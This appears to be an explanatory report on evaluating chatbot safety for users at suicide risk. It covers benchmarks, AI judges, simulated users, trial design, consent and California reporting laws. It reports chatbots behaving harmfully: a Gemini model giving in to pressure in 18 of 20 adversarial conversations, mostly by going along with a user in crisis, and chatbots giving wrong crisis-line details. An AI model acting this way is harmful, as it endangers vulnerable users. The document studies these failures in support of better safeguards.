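VERA-MH, a test from the mental health company Spring Health, uses AI to play the user and to judge the chatbot's responses. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 characters who differ in age, isolation, suicide risk and willingness to talk about it. Ten have no suicide risk, which helps reveal false alarms. Each character has two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot. Testing one company's model costs about $220.

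The AI judge answers up to 35 questions, nearly all yes-or-no, in five areas: whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and respected the limits of AI. It rates each area as best practice, suboptimal or potentially harmful. A single serious failure decides the rating for that area, whereas DistressBench still gives a reply with such a failure credit for everything else it does well.

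The first version of the AI judge matched clinicians' ratings in only 41% to 60% of cases, depending on the area, according to the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025). The team later replaced broad judgements with narrower questions. To test the revised judge, Bentley, Belli and colleagues had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians on each, and reported the results in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026). On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians scored 0.77 with one another, and the main AI judge scored 0.81 against their majority view.

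Some of the disagreements behind those averages were stark. When two clinicians differed, most often one chose "best practice" and the other "potentially harmful," the opposite ends of the scale. The study's four AI judges caught only 77% to 85% of the failures that most clinicians rated potentially harmful. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained on the rubric, so outside clinicians might well agree less.

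VERA-MH and DistressBench results both suggest that AI models are weak at guiding people to help. Rein and colleagues cite VERA-MH results for ten general-purpose models, which did best at detecting risk, but none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding the user to human care. The two tests use different users, rubrics and judges, so their agreement is useful evidence, though both depend on AI judges and on clinicians' views of what a reply should contain.

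A reply can also name a resource and still leave the user without help. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research review, describes a study of 29 general-purpose and mental health chatbots. Most offered emergency resources in response to suicide risk, but the information they gave about those resources was often inaccurate. A judge who looked only for a phone number might have passed a chatbot that gave a wrong one. According to the review, researchers in most studies of this type send a single scripted prompt, and human raters code the answer. These studies don't test how the chatbot responds if the user writes back that nobody picked up.

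### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) gives the full results of the assessment whose parental-alert tests appeared earlier. Its testers posed as teenagers on ordinary ChatGPT accounts and ran the same prompts before and after OpenAI launched the teen version in August 2026. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that replies to 201 of the 390 mental health prompts should include a crisis resource. The testers recorded what each reply contained, and a panel of psychiatrists and other doctors rated its quality.

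| Content of the replies to those 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Common Sense Media concludes that the teen version missed more than one in four warranted referrals, because 26% of its replies included none of the resources in the third row. A reply that only told a frightened 13-year-old to wake their mother would count as a miss, although that may be the easiest advice for a child to follow. The results for suicide and self-harm prompts are more worrying, because hotlines appeared in 88% of those replies before the launch and 77% afterwards.

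ChatGPT also became less likely to check how serious the danger was. Before the launch, nearly all its replies to the 201 prompts contained a question, often about the user's safety, but afterwards only 13% did. At the same time, it offered crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about attention-deficit disorder that the psychiatrists thought needed none.

The before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of the teen settings, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. Common Sense Media also did not calculate how closely its raters agreed.

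### How far to trust the judges

Disagreement among clinicians limits how precise any of these scores can be. In DistressBench, three clinicians checked 300 replies against the rubrics, and their agreement was 0.64 on the same kind of scale. The AI panel scored 0.73 against the individual clinicians. This does not make the panel more expert, because a majority of three is steadier than one person and the researchers chose this panel from 455 combinations for matching these clinicians best.

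A second panel of entirely different judges ranked the models almost identically but scored them more strictly, which lowered the median score from 71.4% to 66.6%. The ranking is therefore more dependable than the percentages.

The clinicians agreed about 90% of the time on resources but only 75% of the time on whether a reply had recognised the user's distress. Rein and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to their instructions, which did not specify whether a reply had to name the danger or could just act on it.

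Agreement on individual criteria also does not prove that a high-scoring reply is good. The clinicians said whether they would send each reply to the user. Replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, compared with 58.2% for replies they would not send, a small difference for a score meant to reflect quality. The clinicians also hardly agreed on which replies to send, with an agreement score of about 0.05.

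### Simulated users and long conversations

AI models do not yet play distressed people very convincingly. Early VERA-MH characters wrote several neat paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. In the later study by Bentley and colleagues, clinicians rated the characters 3.4 out of 5 for overall realism and 2.9 for how they wrote. The clinicians' ratings of how open a character was about suicidal thoughts matched the researchers' instructions only 36.5% of the time. This matters because people who only hint at suicide are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise. The team has since given the characters a memory of what they have said, which seems to make them less repetitive.

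It is unclear what a realistic user should sound like. Belli and colleagues point out that clinicians are probably most familiar with therapy sessions, while people tend to be more direct with chatbots.

DistressBench uses scripted users instead of AI-played ones, but scripted users cannot react to the chatbot's replies. If a chatbot persuades the user to ring a friend, the next message will not mention the call. The researchers checked in a sample of conversations that the scripted messages still made sense after different replies, but this cannot show whether a better reply would have calmed the user or a worse one would have driven them away.

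Both tests are also short. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), a viewpoint by the psychiatry researcher Hamilton Morrin and colleagues, argues that harmful conversations often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. It recommends tracking how a chatbot's replies change during a conversation, and cites a 40-turn OpenAI test on suicide and self-harm. In that test, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave desirable replies less often as the conversation grew longer, while the October version was more stable.

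Rein and colleagues collected a separate set of 20 conversations, each about 40 exchanges long, in which people tried to get one Gemini model to behave unsafely. They succeeded in 18. The model's most common failure was going along with a user in crisis. The result shows a weakness in one model under pressure, but not how often it fails ordinary users. In the main test, clinicians also tried to rate the safety of each reply in a conversation. Their agreement was 0.03, barely above chance, and the researchers discarded the ratings.

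### Testing the model or the whole product

DistressBench and VERA-MH score only the text of a model's reply, not features that a consumer app adds, such as Claude's crisis banner, Gemini's call button or ChatGPT's parental alerts. A model might lose points for omitting a hotline that its app would have displayed above the reply. The scores could also overstate how well users are protected, because they don't test whether a crisis banner appears, and in the ChatGPT Health study it often did not.

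How researchers connect to a model can also affect its score. Through the connection Rein and colleagues used, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned a blank final reply in 7.5% of conversations. This happened in 34.2% of conversations with an escalating user but only 0.8% of those about suicide planning. A content filter apparently caused the blank replies, though people using the consumer app may never encounter it. DistressBench scores a blank reply as zero, which is reasonable because silence doesn't help someone in a crisis. But these zeros make the next version, Fable 5.1, look better than Fable 5, at 71.6% to 69.4%, even though Fable 5.1 did slightly worse in the conversations both versions answered.

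Testing the app can reveal faults that testing the model alone would miss. While one of Common Sense Media's testers was describing sleeplessness and hearing voices, ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two replies the tester preferred. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, it asked another tester to rate the app. Reminders to take a break appeared only twice in nearly 2,000 prompts.

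Product tests can also go wrong because of settings that outsiders don't know about, as happened with the new teen accounts that produced no parental alerts. When OpenAI reviewed the draft, it explained that a parent's and a teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and it has since added this to a help page. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time than that, so their lack of alerts does not show that ChatGPT failed to detect the danger. Others had been linked for longer and still produced none. The delay also means that a parent who links the accounts after a frightening evening may get no alerts for the rest of the night.

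## Testing whether safeguards help real users

Researchers know much more about what chatbots write to people in distress than about what happens to those people afterwards. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) screened 3,137 articles and kept 119. Of the 29 on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested replies to invented scenarios or benchmark questions. Only two examined patients' conversations with a chatbot, and only one was an experiment. A bad reply may hurt one user but not another who ignores it, and Diel and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet researched whether inappropriate replies make users' mental health worse.

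There is more evidence on benefits, but little of it concerns people in crisis. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an analysis of 39 randomised trials in which chatbots slightly reduced depression and anxiety. Most of the trials had a high risk of bias, largely because participants knew whether they were using a chatbot. Varadarajan and colleagues note that such trials tend to exclude people with acute or high-risk conditions. They add that no test of a general-purpose chatbot's replies has been shown to predict what happens to high-risk users.

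### Seven outcomes, from weak to strong

A study can measure a safeguard's effect at several points. The later outcomes in this table are better evidence of safety but harder to measure.

| Outcome | How to measure it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Message shown | Company logs | Whether the user saw it |
| Message noticed | Eye tracking, or a question afterwards | Whether it made sense |
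| Message understood | Asking the user what it offers | Whether they will act on it |
| Link or button clicked | Company logs | Whether anyone answered |
| Person reached | Connection records, or a follow-up question | Whether the contact helped |
| Distress reduced | Short, repeated surveys | Whether the relief lasts |
| Attempt prevented | Comparing attempts between randomised groups | Which individuals the safeguard protected |

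People drop out between these points, even at late stages. The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts* describes a study of callers to the US crisis line. Of the suicidal or distressed callers whom counsellors referred to mental health care, 44% later used it.

Two weak outcomes can also give different results. In the Dutch helpline trial, tailored messages made people say they were more likely to call later but did not increase clicks. The odds ratio for clicking was 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.18). Since 35.7% of the control group clicked, the interval corresponds to a click rate of about 26% to 40% with the tailored messages. The helpline is anonymous, so Van der Burgt could not check whether the people who said they were likely to call later did so.

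Clicks on a hotline button are a proxy outcome, and they can rise while harm stays the same or increases. Suppose a company enlarges its hotline button, which 10,000 users see each week. Of these, 9,000 are upset and 1,000 are in serious danger. Among the upset users, clicks rise from 5% to 10%, or from 450 to 900. Among those in danger, clicks stay at 2%, or 20. Total clicks nearly double, from 470 to 920, but none of the increase comes from people in danger. If the extra calls lengthen the queue and the share of callers who get through falls from 90% to 60%, the number of people in danger who reach a counsellor drops from 18 to 12.

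A company that looks only at how helpful users find its chatbot could also miss problems that are more common among vulnerable users. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people with and without suicidal thoughts in the past year reported similar benefits from AI support. But 44.1% of people without active suicidal thoughts and 66.7% of people with them said a chatbot had normalised a harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others, or reinforced an unfounded belief. So did 19 of the 21 people who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital in the past year.

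### How many people a trial needs

The size of a trial depends on how common the outcome is and how small a change the researchers want to detect. By convention, they usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size (the power). If the outcome occurs in a proportion *p₁* of one group and *p₂* of the other, the number of people needed in each group, or arm, is:

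*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] ÷ (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. To detect a rise in contact with help from 15% to 20%, the trial needs:

7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.16) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 900 people per arm

To detect a fall in suicide attempts from 0.5% to 0.4%, it needs:

7.84 × (0.004975 + 0.003984) ÷ 0.000001 ≈ 70,000 people per arm

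A fall from 0.5% to 0.4% would prevent a fifth of all attempts, but that is only one attempt per 1,000 people, and chance could easily produce such a difference in a small trial. The Dutch trial enrolled 1,222 people in about two months. At that pace, enrolling 140,000 would take about 19 years. By OpenAI's estimates, roughly 1.35 million ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, so OpenAI could in principle find enough participants within days.

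A trial among people at higher risk can be much smaller. If 10% of participants would attempt suicide during the study without the safeguard, the trial needs about 3,200 people per arm to detect the same one-fifth reduction, to 8%. Leaving out high-risk people therefore makes it much harder to learn whether a safeguard prevents attempts.

Trials also have to allow for dropouts. Van der Burgt needed 775 people to finish and expected about 10% to drop out, but 36.8% did. The trial got 772 complete responses only because it had enrolled many more people than planned.

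### Designs for different questions

Many studies survey people only once, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Of the 36 articles on chatbot dependence in the review by Diel and colleagues, 19 looked for correlations at a single point in time. One study followed 3,843 adolescents across two surveys. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. A single survey would have shown that dependent users were more distressed, and readers might have concluded that the chatbot caused the distress.

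The best design depends on the question, and each design has its own main bias.

| Question | Design | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Do users stop noticing a message? | Repeated exposure over several weeks | Annoyed users leave, so the rest seem more attentive |
| Can an impaired person follow it? | Laboratory study of stress or alcohol | The impairment is milder than in a real crisis |
| Which of two safeguards works better in a crisis? | Randomised trial with help in both arms | One arm may answer the follow-up more often |
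| Did a product change help? | Staggered rollout | Other changes happen during the rollout |
| Did a law help? | Comparison across states | States differ, and companies may change their products everywhere |

To study habituation, a company could randomly assign users to see either a fixed disclaimer or an occasional, specific one for a month. Now and then, the chatbot would give a harmless wrong answer, and the researchers would record whether the user checked it. Their analysis should include everyone who started, even users who left because the messages irritated them.

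In a laboratory, researchers could give volunteers alcohol or an alcohol-free drink and ask them to follow a crisis referral, with an actor playing the counsellor. Half would dial a number and half would press a call button. This could show which steps a drunk person finds difficult, but not how hopelessness affects the decision to call. Researchers should not give suicidal people alcohol to find out.

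A staggered rollout introduces a change to randomly ordered groups of users, perhaps one group a week, and compares those who have it with those still waiting. It suits companies because everyone eventually gets the change. But if OpenAI released a new model halfway through, researchers could confuse its effects with the safeguard's, so they have to compare groups within the same week. They should also count outcomes among all users, not just flagged ones, because a more sensitive detector will flag more low-risk people, which lowers the rate of attempts among flagged users even if it prevents none.

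Researchers can estimate a law's effect by comparing the change in a state that passed it with the change in a similar state that didn't. Suppose emergency visits for self-harm among teenagers fall from 50 to 45 per 100,000 in the state with the law and from 50 to 48 in the other. The law's estimated effect is a fall of three per 100,000, because a fall of two would probably have happened without it.

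Researchers could test California's new rules for children by comparing the state with others. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that in many other states, protections for minors apply only once a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. California's protections do not depend on that knowledge, so a child who lies about their age should be better protected there. But Colorado, like California, requires age estimation, and its draft regulations would accept largely the same techniques. A company might build one system and use it nationwide. Comparing states would then show no difference even if the law had helped. Comparing 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds in the same state would avoid part of this problem, although the two groups differ in other ways, such as whether they still live at home.

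### A trial of two referrals

The trial proposed here would test whether a barrier-reducing exchange, like the ones on Koko and the Dutch helpline's website, leads more people to get help than a standard referral does.

The trial recruits from adults who tell a chatbot that they are having suicidal thoughts, in a country with a 24-hour crisis line that accepts calls and texts. The chatbot asks all of them how likely they are to contact the line. Anyone who says "very likely", has begun to harm themselves or says they are about to goes straight to the line instead of joining the trial. People who have attempted suicide before, have a psychiatric diagnosis or have had a few drinks can join if they can still give consent.

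A computer assigns the trial's participants to two equal groups. The standard group gets a supportive reply and a button that calls or texts the crisis line. The exchange group gets the same reply and button, but the chatbot then asks what puts them off contacting the crisis line and responds truthfully. The button stays on the screen throughout, so the exchange does not delay anyone who decides to call. A third group could get the question without a response, which would show whether asking is enough, but adding it would require 50% more participants.

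The main outcome is a two-way conversation with a crisis counsellor, another professional or a trusted person within 24 hours. Clicks and voicemails don't count. Secondary outcomes are distress, suicidal thoughts, and whether the person felt the contact had helped. The researchers also record suicide attempts, but the trial is much too small to test for a difference between arms. If 0.5% of participants attempted suicide, there would be about seven or eight attempts in each arm.

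**Size and follow-up.** The trial enrols 1,500 people per arm. If 35% of them don't answer the follow-up, 975 remain, which is more than the 900 needed to detect a rise from 15% to 20%. The researchers could also count everyone who doesn't answer as having had no contact. The rates would then be 9.75% and 13%, and detecting that difference requires about 1,500 people per arm. Both calculations assume that the same share of people in each arm don't answer. The researchers send short messages after 24 hours, seven days and 90 days, identically worded in both arms because a friendly check-in may itself help.

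The researchers record deaths, suicide attempts, hospital admissions, unwanted police visits and abandoned calls. They also check whether people in either group stop telling the chatbot how they feel. They report the results separately for participants with a past suicide attempt or recent hospital stay, because a benefit for the majority could otherwise hide harm to those in the greatest danger.

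**Stopping rule.** An independent committee reviews every death and serious attempt immediately, and compares the arms after 1,000 and 2,000 participants. It stops the trial early for benefit only if the difference in contact would arise by chance in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials. Pausing for harm requires much less evidence. Enrolment pauses for a full review if at least eight of the first ten serious events occur in the exchange arm, which would happen about 5% of the time even if the arms were equally safe. Enrolment also pauses if the crisis line's usual wait exceeds five minutes, because the trial should not send people into a queue.

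This trial could show that the exchange gets more people to talk to someone. To learn whether it prevents attempts, researchers would need to run a much larger study or combine many trials that measured attempts the same way.

### Consent and the duty to intervene

The researchers have to ask for consent at a time when a participant's judgement may be poor. A person's capacity to consent depends on the decision, and this one is fairly simple, because both arms of the study offer the same crisis line and nobody loses help by refusing. The chatbot could explain the study in three sentences, then ask the person what will happen if they say no. Anyone who cannot answer would get the standard referral and would not be enrolled.

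This check will exclude some of the people who most need a better safeguard. Advance consent could allow a few of them to take part. A company could ask users when they are not in crisis whether they would join such a study if they ever wrote about suicide, then remind them of their answer if they did. If only one in 20 of ChatGPT's 1.35 million weekly users in this group had agreed, 67,500 would be available each week, although people who agree in advance may not be typical. Anyone who changed their mind during the crisis should be free to leave at once. It may be reasonable to hold people to a safety measure they chose when they were well, but an earlier "yes" to research should carry less weight because research mainly benefits others.

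In some emergency medicine trials, doctors enrol unconscious patients with an ethics board's approval and ask for consent when they recover. Delaying consent is harder to justify for chatbot users, who are usually conscious and able to refuse.

Protecting privacy makes follow-up difficult. Van der Burgt collected no names or IP addresses, which may have encouraged people to answer honestly but left no way to contact them later. The proposed trial needs a phone number or email address. A university could store these separately from the answers, keep them from the chatbot company, and delete them after the final follow-up. The call button could also send a random code, so the crisis line could confirm that a conversation took place without sharing what was said.

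Researchers who ask participants about suicide attempts will sometimes get an answer that requires action. They must decide in advance who reads replies overnight, when to call an ambulance, and how to find the person. They should explain these rules before asking for consent, even if knowing them leads some people to hide how they feel. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a review, describes proposals for apps to ask whether users want to add the contact details of trusted relatives. Researchers could ask participants the same question when they enrol. They have to accept that helping participants in danger may make the two arms of the trial more alike and any effect on attempts harder to detect.

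Ethics boards and companies may prefer to exclude high-risk people because they fear a death during the study. But those people will go on using chatbots, with safeguards that nobody has tested on anyone in their condition. Whether it is acceptable to include them depends largely on what the control group receives. In a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, the control group was on a waiting list, SmarterArticles reports. It would be wrong to make someone in a suicidal crisis wait for help to create a control group. In a trial that compares two active safeguards, everyone gets at least the help that the product already offers.

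### What California's reports will count

From 1 July 2027, California's SB 243 will require companies to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post data from the reports online. According to the text published by LegiScan, each report must include the number of crisis referrals the company issued in the previous calendar year, and its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts and for stopping the chatbot from producing replies about suicidal thoughts or actions. The first reports should therefore cover 2026.

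The only number in the report counts messages shown, the weakest of the seven outcomes. It does not measure how many people saw a referral, clicked on it, or reached someone. A company would report 10,000 whether it showed ten referrals each to 1,000 users or one each to 10,000 users. The report also omits the total number of users, their ages, and the detector's error rates. A company's count could double because its users were in greater distress, its detector had improved, or it had gained users. A detector that missed most crises would produce a low count, which could look reassuring.

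An earlier version of SB 243 would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often their chatbots raised the subject themselves. The second count would have given outsiders some information about the chatbots' conduct. The final law requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but they don't have to report how accurate those methods are.

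The reports will also be a poor way to study the effects of SB 1119, whose main duties toward children start on 1 July 2027. The 2027 count will combine the six months before that date with the six months after it, and will not separate children from adults.

SB 1119 will produce more informative records, but most will not be public. Under the text published by GovBuddy, a company that relied only on public benchmarks to assess the risks to children must explain why. The law also requires tests of the safety features with children and parents, first due by 1 January 2028. These could measure whether users notice and understand a safeguard. Independent audits are required too, but an audit report submitted to the attorney general is confidential. A June 2026 draft would have created a process for researchers to obtain anonymised, aggregated audit data, according to an analysis for the California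 State Assembly. The official summary of the final law does not mention this process.

A few more totals would make the SB 243 reports much more useful without identifying anyone. Companies could report how many different people received a referral, by broad age group, and how many pressed the call button and got through. They could also have clinicians check a random sample of conversations, including unflagged ones, and publish the detector's estimated error rates. SB 243 limits the official report to the three listed items, so either the legislature would have to amend the law or companies would have to publish the other figures voluntarily.
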